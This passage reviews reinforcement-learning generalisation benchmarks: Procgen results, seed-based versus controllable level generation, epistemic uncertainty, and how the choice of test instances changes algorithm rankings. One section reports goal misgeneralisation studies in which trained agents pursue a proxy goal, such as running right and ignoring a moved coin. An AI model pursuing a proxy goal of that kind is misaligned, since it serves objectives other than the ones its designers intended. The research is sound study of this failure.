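Another of their experiments, in which they picked one difficult level by hand in each of eight of the games and trained PPO only on that level, fits this explanation. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight. An agent that starts by moving at random almost never reaches the reward in such a level, so it has nothing to learn from. In a large and varied set of levels, it can succeed by chance in the easier ones first.

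With the recommended 500 training levels, agents overfit substantially in most games. In some games the gap between training and test performance was small, but only because the agents also did badly on the training levels.

Larger networks learned faster and generalised better to new levels, although they might have been expected to memorise more. The researchers compared IMPALA in its ordinary width with versions two and four times as wide, which have roughly four and sixteen times as many parameters. The small network from DQN, a common choice for Atari, almost completely failed to train.

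The ranking of algorithms on earlier benchmarks did not carry over to Procgen. Rainbow had beaten PPO on the Sonic levels when neither had first trained on other levels. On Procgen, with unlimited training levels, PPO was much more consistent, though Rainbow was clearly better in several games.

### Agents that played the same levels in the same order

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels instead of random ones, using the easy setting. Each episode began on the first level, the agent moved to the next level when it completed one, and any failure ended the episode. This resembles Atari, where a player sees later parts of the game only by surviving the earlier ones.

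In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and judging by their training scores, they seemed to be making steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order, the scores fell sharply. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

The experiment shows that training curves can mislead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed order. Agents rarely got beyond the 20th level, so they had practised on about 20 levels at most, and most often on the first few. Even agents trained on 100 levels in random order overfitted badly, so a shortage of different levels could explain much of the collapse.

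### The case for generated levels

One argument for procedural generation is that a generator can produce as many levels as an experiment needs without extra design work. The Sonic benchmark had 47 training levels, and Cobbe and colleagues thought that agents struggled to generalise from so few and that progress was hard to measure.

Procedural generation also makes it easy to separate training levels from test levels, because two sets of seeds that don't overlap give two samples from the same distribution. When levels are made by hand, an agent might do worse on the test only because the test levels happen to be harder, but such differences average out over enough generated levels.

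Memorising levels doesn't help an agent that has an unlimited supply of them, but an agent can still memorise its levels if it trains on only 200 or 500, and the test is designed to detect this.

Every CoinRun level comes from the same program, which limits how much the levels can vary, even though the developers describe the supply of content as near-infinite. For example, none of the program's billions of seeds produces a level with the coin on the left.

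### A tower, small grids and a dungeon

Several other environments with generated levels appeared in the same years. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) is a three-dimensional game in which the player climbs a tower of up to 100 floors. For each floor, the generator first produces a plan of what the player has to do, such as find a key, solve a puzzle and unlock a door. It then turns the plan into a grid of rooms and fills them from templates.

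Obstacle Tower has two tests of generalisation. In the weak one, an agent trains on 100 seeds and plays five new ones. The strong one adds a visual style absent from training. The researchers trained agents on towers in the "Ancient" and "Moorish" styles and tested them on "Industrial" ones. Researchers can thus set the visual style directly, which the standard Procgen protocol doesn't allow. The agents performed far below human level. According to *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues, 2020), most of the best entries in a later competition relied on human demonstrations or on extra rewards for intermediate steps. The paper's own agent used neither and came seventh.

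MiniGrid is an open-source collection of small, visually simple grid worlds with walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. Most of its tasks generate a new room for every episode, as *Rank the Episodes* (2021) explains. The agent sees only part of the grid and earns a reward only if it completes the task. MiniGrid is partly controllable, because researchers can often adjust the difficulty by setting the size of the rooms. *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for teaching agents to follow instructions, builds on this feature.

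NetHack is a text-based dungeon game with more than 50 generated levels, and people often need years to win it for the first time. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) made it available to reinforcement learning researchers, arguing that a generated environment must be both complex and fast to remain a useful test for long. A year later, the full game was still too hard for reinforcement learning agents. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) added that researchers can hardly study one question in isolation, because the environment uses the game's own generator. MiniHack lets them build their own tasks from NetHack's parts. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, still described NetHack as especially hard for agents that learn from scratch, because rewards are rare and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

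### A competition with hidden games

Testing on new levels guards against agents that memorise, but designers can still tune an algorithm to the 16 familiar games. The Procgen competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 therefore added four games that participants never saw. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report that 545 people registered. Participants submitted training code instead of finished agents, and the organisers ran it. This resembles the secret test that Whiteson and colleagues had proposed in 2011, with the organisers acting as the trusted third party.

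In the final round, the organisers trained the ten best teams' programs on all 20 games, for 8 million steps each. One track limited training to 200 levels per game and the other set no limit. Each score is a mean normalised return, taken from the best of three trials and therefore slightly flattering. These are some of the results:

| Team | Algorithm | 200 levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
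| TRI | PPG | 0.608 (1st) | 0.768 (1st) |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 (2nd) | 0.670 (7th) |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.490 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 (8th) | 0.734 (2nd) |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

PPG extends PPO by training the policy and the estimate of future reward partly in separate phases, and P3O makes more use of past experience. Schapke's program came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL's rose from seventh to second. The comparison isn't exact, because teams could submit different programs to the two tracks, but it supports the earlier view of Cobbe and colleagues that learning quickly from unlimited levels and learning general skills from a few are different abilities.

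MSRL's result also shows how much scores depend on tuning. The team kept the baseline's algorithm but added L2 regularisation, used a larger network and searched extensively for good settings, which raised the score on 200 levels from 0.200 to 0.529. It found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout, all of which had helped in CoinRun. TRI, the winner, did use augmentation and found that randomly shifting the image worked most consistently.

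### Procgen scores from 2024 to 2026

The easy setting with 200 training levels and 25 million steps has become the usual one. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, call it the most frequently used in the literature and chose it because they had limited computing power. A single run through all 16 games takes about 48 GPU-hours in the easy setting and 384 in the hard one, which probably explains much of the easy setting's popularity.

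Researchers agree less on the details of the test. *Explore-Go* (2024) tests on 100 levels sampled from the full distribution. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on the full range of levels except those used in training. The hard setting has also changed. Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 levels and 200 million training steps, but Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, give it as 1,000 levels and 100 million steps.

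Researchers have also used 200 levels in other kinds of experiment. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses recorded play from 200 levels to train a world model, a learned simulator in which the agent practises, and then tests the agent on other levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also trains on 200 levels, half easy and half hard, but reports scores on those same levels, so the scores don't measure generalisation.

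Recent papers often summarise results with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the normalised scores and averages the rest. Three of them report these test scores after 25 million steps:

| Source | New method | Comparison | Score of comparison | Score of new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesson and Jiang (2024) | VSOP-3D+ | VSOP | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Klein and colleagues (2025) | HYPER++ | Same additions, ordinary geometry | 0.35 | 0.40 |
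| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Stabilised deep Q-learning | PPO | 0.27 | 0.39 |

VSOP is a policy-learning algorithm designed to explore well. Jesson and Jiang gave it the last 16 frames instead of one, a network that processes them as video, and twice as many filters per layer. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that showing the agent several frames made little difference. Jesson and Jiang did not test the number of frames and the number of filters separately, so it is unclear which change mattered. An eight-frame version of the network did not help PPO in the same way and made it worse in some games.

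In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) represent game states in a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance, much as the number of possible futures does. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) work on DQN-type algorithms.

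The two newer methods scored lower than plain VSOP had in 2024. The table shows that scores have not risen steadily from year to year, and that an agent can beat its paper's own baseline and still fall well short of the best published results. It doesn't show that the field has gone backwards, because these papers were not meant to set a record and they differ in their algorithms and in how they measured the score.

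Some of the gains come from small changes to the network. Trumpp and colleagues averaged each of the network's final feature maps down to a single number. Their largest network then scored 17% higher on new levels than ordinary IMPALA, with 35% fewer parameters. They began studying this part of the network after a programming mistake shrank it to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well. An entrant in the 2020 competition had already found that average pooling at the same point improved performance.

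Some Procgen games remain difficult. Chen and colleagues made large gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards are frequent, but much smaller ones in Chaser, Heist and Maze. Heist is the clearest failure in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026). After 25 million steps on 200 levels, Keshari's PPO agents averaged 6.94 out of 10 on the training levels and 3.00 on new ones. A random policy averaged 3.15 on the same new levels.

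## What testing by random seed cannot measure: the criticism of 2021

When Keshari's agents did no better than random moves on new Heist levels, the scores did not show why. The new mazes may have been too large or had too many locks. One could test this by adding locks to a maze without changing its walls, but standard Procgen doesn't offer that control. Kirk and colleagues criticised generated benchmarks for this lack of control in their survey, posted in 2021 and published in 2023.

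### Three ways to use a set of seeds

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments, and in 21 of them a seed determines at least part of each instance. For 11 of these, including Procgen and the NetHack Learning Environment, their table lists only the seed. The other ten, including Obstacle Tower and MiniHack, also have properties that a researcher can set, so the criticism only partly applies to them.

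Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated levels, so a set of seeds has no structure beyond its size. A researcher can therefore choose only how many levels to train on. There is also little to decide about the test, because any random sample of seeds only estimates the score on the full distribution. This leaves three possible protocols.

A benchmark can train an agent on a single level and test it on all the others. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that does this, probably because it is too hard. They think it unreasonable to expect an agent trained from scratch on one NetHack level to cope with very different levels, which may contain things it has never seen. Benchmarks with controllable environments do sometimes use a single training context, mostly when the test changes only how the task looks, such as its colours or the camera angle.

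The second protocol uses a set of levels, such as Procgen's 200 or 500, small enough that an agent can do well on it without doing well on the full distribution. This protocol measures what Kirk and colleagues call context efficiency, or how much an agent can learn from a limited number of contexts.

In the third protocol, the agent trains on nearly all seeds and the researcher holds back a few for the test. This is common with MiniGrid and NetHack. It mainly measures how well an agent learns the game and only weakly tests generalisation.

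All these protocols can show how many levels an agent needs, but they can't show which kinds of level it can handle.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose that half the levels of a platform game are long and half have many enemies, and that the two properties are independent. In this made-up example, agent A often fails on long levels, while agent B often fails on levels with many enemies. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent completes.

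| Type of level (a quarter of all levels each) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Short, few enemies | 100 | 100 |
| Long, few enemies | 60 | 100 |
| Short, many enemies | 100 | 60 |
| Long, many enemies | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

Agents A and B both average 80% on a seed-based benchmark. Someone who needs an agent for long levels with few enemies should choose B, and a developer should work on a different problem to improve A than to improve B, but the average doesn't help with either decision.

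Comparing the agents level by level would show that they fail on different seeds, but a researcher couldn't tell why from the seed numbers. Kirk and colleagues point out that the researcher would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart to find its hidden parameters. Setting those parameters to chosen values often takes even more work.

Even labelling the levels may not be enough. In CoinRun, the same difficulty number influences both how long a level is and how often obstacles appear, so the two tend to vary together. A researcher who can only sort existing levels will have trouble separating their effects.

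It is also hard to test whether an agent can handle a new combination of familiar things. The researcher has to know that the combination never appeared in training, which Kirk and colleagues consider difficult to check in Procgen or NetHack.

### The coin at the end of the level

Sorting levels can't help with a property that the generator never varies, such as the coin's position in CoinRun, which is always the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested what agents do when the coin is elsewhere.

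Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, which was more than enough levels, judging by the earlier CoinRun results. They then changed the generator to put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In training, running to the right had always earned the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

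Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved right, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50%. The coin evidently often lies in the path of anything that moves right, and the trained agent may have done slightly better because it is good at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. The paper promotes a company's remedy, but these two figures don't depend on that remedy.

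Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. All 114 times an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The part of the agent that chose actions had therefore learned to go right, even past the place the critic had learned to value most.

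When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The experimenters had to change the program that generates the levels, because more seeds could never have had this effect.

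Similar failures occurred outside CoinRun. Agents trained on a version of Maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. This persisted unless the cheese's position varied over quite a large region during training. In an adaptation of Heist, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

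### Rare variations

A generator may vary an important property too rarely to affect training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and the highest possible return is 1. An agent that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible average. If training stops once the agent is that close, it may never learn to look for the cheese.

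In their experiments with small generated mazes, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals, both in a maze with cheese in the corner and in a task with keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

The same arithmetic applies to test scores. If only 1% of the test levels have the cheese elsewhere, an agent that fails all of them lowers its average score by one percentage point, which a reader would hardly notice.

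Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's actual return. An agent that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method repeats those levels more often. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods they tried led to the right goal when 1% of the generated levels placed the cheese away from the corner. When the generator produced no such levels, methods that could only replay existing levels had none to choose, but a method that also edited levels could still succeed if its edits could create them.

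### Agents that differ only in new situations

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, so it followed colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* examined this preference with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed for the training run could change the preference.

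These agents are real counterparts to A and B. If every level contains only a yellow line, an agent that prefers yellow and one that prefers lines go to the same place, so testing them on more such levels would not reveal the difference.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents in generated mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them on a second object. In the test, each agent chose between the objects in 276 pairs. Shape tended to influence the choice more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. Agents kept a preference for features of the first object after training on the second.

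The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. They could measure this only because they chose the objects in each maze themselves and used the generator only for the walls.

Agents can fail in similar ways in games without generated levels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents systematically fail on simplified versions of the Atari games they trained on.

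### Why a finite set of levels leaves an agent uncertain

Even if a generator varies everything that matters, a finite set of training levels leaves some uncertainty about the other levels. Ghosh and colleagues describe this uncertainty mathematically. In their simplest example, an agent keeps guessing what a picture of clothing shows until it is right. Many rules for naming clothes fit all the training pictures but give different answers for a new one. The agent sees the whole picture but doesn't know which rule is correct, so in effect part of the state is hidden from it.

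Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" because the hidden part comes from a lack of knowledge. Let $D$ be everything the agent could learn from its training contexts. Each episode begins by drawing a complete environment $\mathcal{M}$ from all those compatible with $D$, with the more probable ones drawn more often. In the clothing example, each $\mathcal{M}$ corresponds to one possible naming rule. The agent isn't told which environment it is in. The return of a policy $\pi$ in this problem is

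$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return if $\mathcal{M}$ is the true environment. If the initial assumptions about which environments are likely are correct, this equals the return one should expect in the test. The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for a problem with hidden information, even if every level is fully visible.

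Such a policy may behave differently from one that is best in training. Suppose that, judging from the training pictures, a new picture shows a pullover with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent with memory should guess "pullover" and then, if that is wrong, "coat". It makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always gives its most likely answer will keep guessing "pullover" even when the picture shows a coat.

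An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing each label $y$ with a fixed probability $\pi(y)$. When $y$ is correct, it needs $1/\pi(y)$ guesses on average. The expected total, $\sum_y p(y)/\pi(y)$, is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. Here the best agent guesses "pullover" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. Guessing with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would give an average of 1.

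This helps explain why more random actions improved test scores in CoinRun, but the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent should probably follow a fixed route in a maze like those it trained on, but it may do better to explore at random in an unfamiliar one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that standard ways of adding randomness, which do not account for this difference, can perform arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy.

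They also built an algorithm called LEEP on this idea. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four gives a high probability. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

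The small-set protocol therefore measures something important, how well an agent acts on limited knowledge, but its score doesn't show what the agent was uncertain about.

### The claim that generated levels test representation learning

*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) raised a different objection, arguing that generated levels are more suitable for evaluating representation learning than generalisation. Representation learning means learning to turn raw input, such as the pixels of an image, into an internal description that is useful for choosing actions. In Procgen's Maze, for example, an agent has to work out from the picture where the mouse, the cheese and the walls are before it can find a route. Benjamins and colleagues had an interest in the comparison because they were introducing their own benchmark with adjustable parameters.

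The 2021 critics support the claim by noting that Procgen's creators used the benchmark to show that the IMPALA network was better than the small network from DQN. The difference between the two networks was large, and it was also large in CoinRun.

Later work also connects representations to the generalisation gap. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and examined the internal representation just before the network chooses an action or estimates future reward. A linear classifier given only this representation could identify which level an agent was in with 49% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The generalisation gap tended to be larger when the representation contained more information about the level, with a correlation of 0.6 across games and ways of choosing training levels.

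However, reducing this information did not reliably produce a better agent. When Garcin and colleagues favoured training levels that were hard to identify from the representation, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19%. Of all the strategies they compared, this one gave the smallest gap but also the worst test scores, because the agents learned less in training.

Other results can't be explained by representations alone. In the clothing experiment, working by elimination was better because of what the agent did after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better representations can't fully solve this kind of problem. LEEP's results on Procgen support this, especially since training several policies without the penalty for disagreement helped less in Maze. Better vision wouldn't have fixed the CoinRun agents either, because nothing in their training indicated that the coin mattered more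 than the end of the level.

The claim also combines generating levels with showing them as images, which are separate choices. Procgen does both, but a benchmark can do either alone. NetHack's levels are generated and visually simple, and two of the environments in CARL use images. Kirk and colleagues point out that representation learning still matters without images, because an agent in NetHack has to make sense of many different objects and situations. A direct test of the claim would give some agents the levels as images and others the same levels as coordinates, then compare the generalisation gaps.

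On this evidence, Benjamins and colleagues are right that Procgen scores depend heavily on representation learning. But they go too far in contrasting representation learning with generalisation, since the scores also reflect how an agent acts under uncertainty. A single average combines these abilities in unknown proportions, and Kirk and colleagues make much the same complaint about factors of variation.

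### Where generated levels are still needed

Kirk and colleagues don't suggest giving up procedural generation. In 42 of the 55 environments they surveyed, instances differ in their starting states, which include level layouts, and they think generation is often the only good way to produce a large variety of these. A single number can describe friction, but a 25×25 maze has hundreds of cells that may or may not be walls, and nobody could set them all by hand for thousands of mazes.

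Adjustable parameters can also miss problems, because they cover only what a designer thought of. If CoinRun had let researchers set the length of a level and the number of enemies but not the position of the coin, they could have varied both settings indefinitely without finding the problem. Adjustable parameters are useful for testing for a problem that someone already suspects.

A researcher who wants to know which of two algorithms does better across the levels a generator produces can compare their average scores on random levels. Kirk and colleagues accept that generated benchmarks test generalisation in this general sense. But they doubt that any single measure can capture progress, because a change that improves generalisation in some settings may harm it in others. For new environments, they recommend generating part of each instance and letting researchers control the properties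 they want to study.

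## How the choice of test instances changes which algorithm wins, 2022

In applied fields such as traffic control, medicine and chemistry, researchers often compared learning algorithms on one instance or a handful, instead of averaging over many as benchmarks with random levels do. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined how much the choice of instances affects which algorithm wins.

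### One task, many instances

A traffic signal controller decides which lanes get a green light, and when. Intersections differ in their number of lanes, turning lanes and amount of traffic, so "traffic signal control" covers a whole family of instances. Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that a real task can easily have hundreds or thousands of instances. They call it task underspecification when researchers name such a task, test on one or a few instances, and draw conclusions about the whole family.

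The paper describes three common ways of choosing the test instance. Some researchers pick a more or less arbitrary one, such as a particular real intersection. Others build a generic one, such as a typical course of cancer for a program that plans chemotherapy. Others simplify the instance, as in a study of chemical reactions that simulated instruments without measurement errors.

Whiteson and colleagues warned in 2011 about this kind of evaluation overfitting, in which the choice of test instances changes which algorithm wins. The 2022 study measured how far the rankings of current algorithms shift.

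### Weighting the instances

Jayawardana and colleagues define the overall performance of a method $R$ as a weighted average over all the instances in the family:

$$E_R = \sum_{i} p_i \, s_{R,i}$$

Here $s_{R,i}$ is the method's normalised score on instance $i$, and $p_i$ is the weight of that instance, which reflects how common or important it is. The formula resembles the expected return over a context distribution, but the method trains a new policy for each instance, and the score measures how well that policy does there. In a zero-shot test, a single policy plays every instance.

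A made-up example shows how two methods can swap ranks. The scores are average delays per vehicle, scaled so that a simple timer scores 1, and lower is better.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet intersection | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Busy intersection | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Average in a city with 80% quiet intersections | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Average in a city with 50% quiet intersections | 1.00 | 0.95 |

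A is better for the first city and B for the second. The two algorithms tie when four sevenths (about 57%) of the intersections are quiet. A researcher who tested only a quiet intersection would recommend A to both cities, and one who tested only a busy intersection would recommend B.

The definition assumes that someone supplies the weights. A city can count its intersections, but there is no such count for an abstract task like balancing a pole. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that equal weights can introduce bias. If a collection of environments includes many slight variants of one environment, equal weighting counts that environment many times.

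The weights come instead from a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to get the highest score, while the other picks environments and a reference algorithm for normalising to keep that score low. The weights at equilibrium are meant to stop any algorithm from benefiting from an over-represented environment. This suits the paper's aim of finding which algorithms work widely with little tuning. A city that knows its own intersections would do better to weight them by their real frequencies.

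Normalisation can also change how algorithms rank. Suppose algorithm A scores 10 and 20 in two environments, and B scores 20 and 10. Dividing each score by A's score in the same environment gives A an average of 1 and B an average of 1.25, while dividing by B's scores reverses those averages. In a less artificial case from *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, Q-Parl2 came second of eight algorithms when the researchers normalised by percentiles and last when they used ratios.

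### Three control tasks with five instances each

Jayawardana and colleagues began with three simulated tasks, in which the goal was to fly a small quadcopter through an obstacle course, swing a pendulum upright, or make a three-part robot swim. They defined five instances of each task by changing the lengths of the obstacles, the mass and length of the pendulum, or the sizes of the robot's segments. One instance was the easiest, and another was the average of the other four. They checked that all five were solvable, then trained and tested three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and TD3) separately on each instance.

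The quadcopter's score is the fraction of the course it covers before it crashes or reaches the goal. PPO and TRPO scored equally well on the easiest course, but PPO's score was about 0.75 higher on another course with different obstacle lengths. Simplified instances generally gave higher scores, so a researcher who simplifies a task will probably overestimate how well a method works.

PPO could handle some instances but not others. It kept crashing into the same obstacle on two of the five courses, and it failed to learn one of the pendulum instances and one of the swimmers.

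The researchers suggest two reasons. A narrower gap between obstacles requires the agent to try particular actions that it wouldn't need on a wider course. The reward function may also suit only the standard instance. For example, the pendulum's reward includes a penalty for using a lot of force, and the designer has to choose its size. A penalty that works for a light pendulum may discourage an agent from pushing hard enough to lift a heavy one. The designer has then tuned the task itself to one instance, regardless of which algorithm is being tested.

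### Traffic lights in Salt Lake City

The main experiment used six controllers from a benchmark that Ault and Sharon presented in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021). Four of them learn:

- IDQN trains a separate DQN agent for each intersection.
- IPPO uses nearly the same network but trains it with PPO.
- MPLight bases its decisions on "pressure", the difference between the queue in an incoming lane and the queue in the lane it leads to.
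- MPLight* adds further sensor data to MPLight.

The other two do not learn. The fixed-time controller repeats the same cycle of green lights, with durations that an engineer has tuned. Max pressure gives the green light to whichever combination of movements has the highest total pressure.

Jayawardana and colleagues grouped 345 intersections with traffic lights in Salt Lake City into 164 distinct instances. Six features describe each instance: number of lanes, speed limit, lane length, traffic flow, number of left-turn lanes and number of right-turn lanes. They weighted each instance by its frequency in the city and scored each method by the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed-time controller. For comparison, they also ran all six methods on a single intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, from the original benchmark.

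Jayawardana and colleagues rank the controllers as follows, where first place means the shortest delay:

| Controller | Does it learn? | Place at one intersection in Ingolstadt | Place across 164 instances in Salt Lake City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | No | 5th | 1st |
| Max pressure | No | 1st | 2nd |
| IDQN | Yes | 2nd | 3rd |
| MPLight | Yes | 3rd | 4th |
| MPLight* | Yes | 6th | 5th |
| IPPO | Yes | 4th | 6th |

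IPPO's delays were 16% shorter than those of an untuned timer in Ingolstadt (a score of 0.84), but about 70% longer across Salt Lake City (about 1.7). Both non-learning controllers did better than all four learning controllers.

The most important change for a traffic engineer is that the tuned timer rose from fifth place to first. Among the learning methods, only IPPO and MPLight* swapped places. Max pressure had already beaten every learning method in Ingolstadt, so the single-intersection results were partly right.

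The comparison also changes both the number of intersections and the city. Ingolstadt's intersection does not belong to the Salt Lake City family, so some of the difference may come from the change of city. However, the scores of all the learning methods also varied widely within Salt Lake City, while the scores of the two non-learning methods varied less, so choosing a single intersection there would have been risky too.

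In Ault and Sharon's results, the ranking of IPPO and IDQN reverses between two single intersections. At the one in Ingolstadt, IPPO had the shortest average delay of the learning methods, at 19.9 seconds, compared with 21.5 for IDQN. At the one in Cologne, IPPO had the longest, at 55.1 seconds, compared with 26.1 for IDQN.

These figures come from each method's best training episode, which overstates the performance of an unstable method like IPPO. Over the last ten episodes, IDQN beat every other learning method in five of the benchmark's six realistic tasks. This may be why IPPO led in Ingolstadt in the original study but not when Jayawardana and colleagues repeated the test.

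Tuning and training time probably matter too. Ault and Sharon used the same learning settings everywhere, and IPPO needed about 1,400 episodes to settle, compared with about 100 for IDQN. The fixed-time controller had the advantage of being tuned, although tuning it is quick and takes few resources. Jayawardana and colleagues state that their results are not evidence against using reinforcement learning for traffic signals.

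### Hundreds of versions of standard tasks

Jayawardana and colleagues then turned to three tasks that researchers often use to test new algorithms: balancing a pole on a cart (cartpole), swinging up a pendulum, and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" robot run. They listed a few values for each physical parameter and made an instance from every combination. For cartpole, four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three force settings and three strengths of gravity gave 576 instances. The pendulum had 180 and the half-cheetah 120. They weighted all instances equally.

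On the standard cartpole, PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS (a simple random search method) all reached the maximum score of 1.0. Across the family of cartpole instances, PPO came first, solving 61% optimally, followed by TRPO with 56%, then DQN and ARS. For the pendulum, TRPO was best on the standard instance, but SAC was best across the family. For the half-cheetah, SAC and TRPO stayed first and second, while PPO and TD3 swapped the last two places.

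All four methods struggled on nearly 17% of the cartpole instances. The researchers had checked that instances of the earlier tasks were solvable, but they don't report doing so for these. A grid that combines its heaviest cart with its weakest force may include instances that no controller could solve. Unsolvable instances lower every method's score without helping to distinguish between methods.

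The paper also tested five random weightings instead of equal ones. PPO was the best method for cartpole under one weighting and the worst under another. This result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't describe how the weightings were generated. If all 576 instances had received independent weights of roughly similar size, most of the differences would have averaged out, so the weightings that reversed the order were probably concentrated on a fairly small part of the family. Moderate disagreement about the weights might change the ranking much less.

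Researchers also compare general-purpose algorithms on suites of several tasks, using one standard instance of each task. To test how much the choice of instance matters, Jayawardana and colleagues combined the pendulum and half-cheetah families with 120 versions of Mountain Car. Choosing one instance from each family gives 180 × 120 × 120, or about 2.6 million, suites. The table shows how often each algorithm achieved each rank.

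| Algorithm | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 43% | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| TRPO | 26% | 25% | 30% | 18% |
| PPO | 19% | 30% | 28% | 24% |
| TD3 | 12% | 16% | 23% | 48% |

On the standard instances, SAC ranked first, followed by TRPO, PPO and TD3. SAC was also the most frequent winner across all the suites, but a different algorithm won in 57% of them.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a larger study, found the same kind of sensitivity in algorithms that learn from recorded data. It searched for groups of tasks that favour particular algorithms, and found groups of 12, 10 and 12 tasks in which ACT, DT and BCQ, respectively, came first by a clear margin. A well-known earlier evaluation also used 12 tasks, so these groups are not unusually small. They were chosen as extreme cases, though, and rankings from randomly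 chosen groups agreed better with the full ranking as the groups grew.

### Estimating the average from a sample of instances

Testing a learning algorithm on a whole family is expensive, because each instance requires a new training run. One would like to spend the budget on the instances that contribute most to the average, but nobody knows an instance's contribution before training on it. Jayawardana and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a smaller set:

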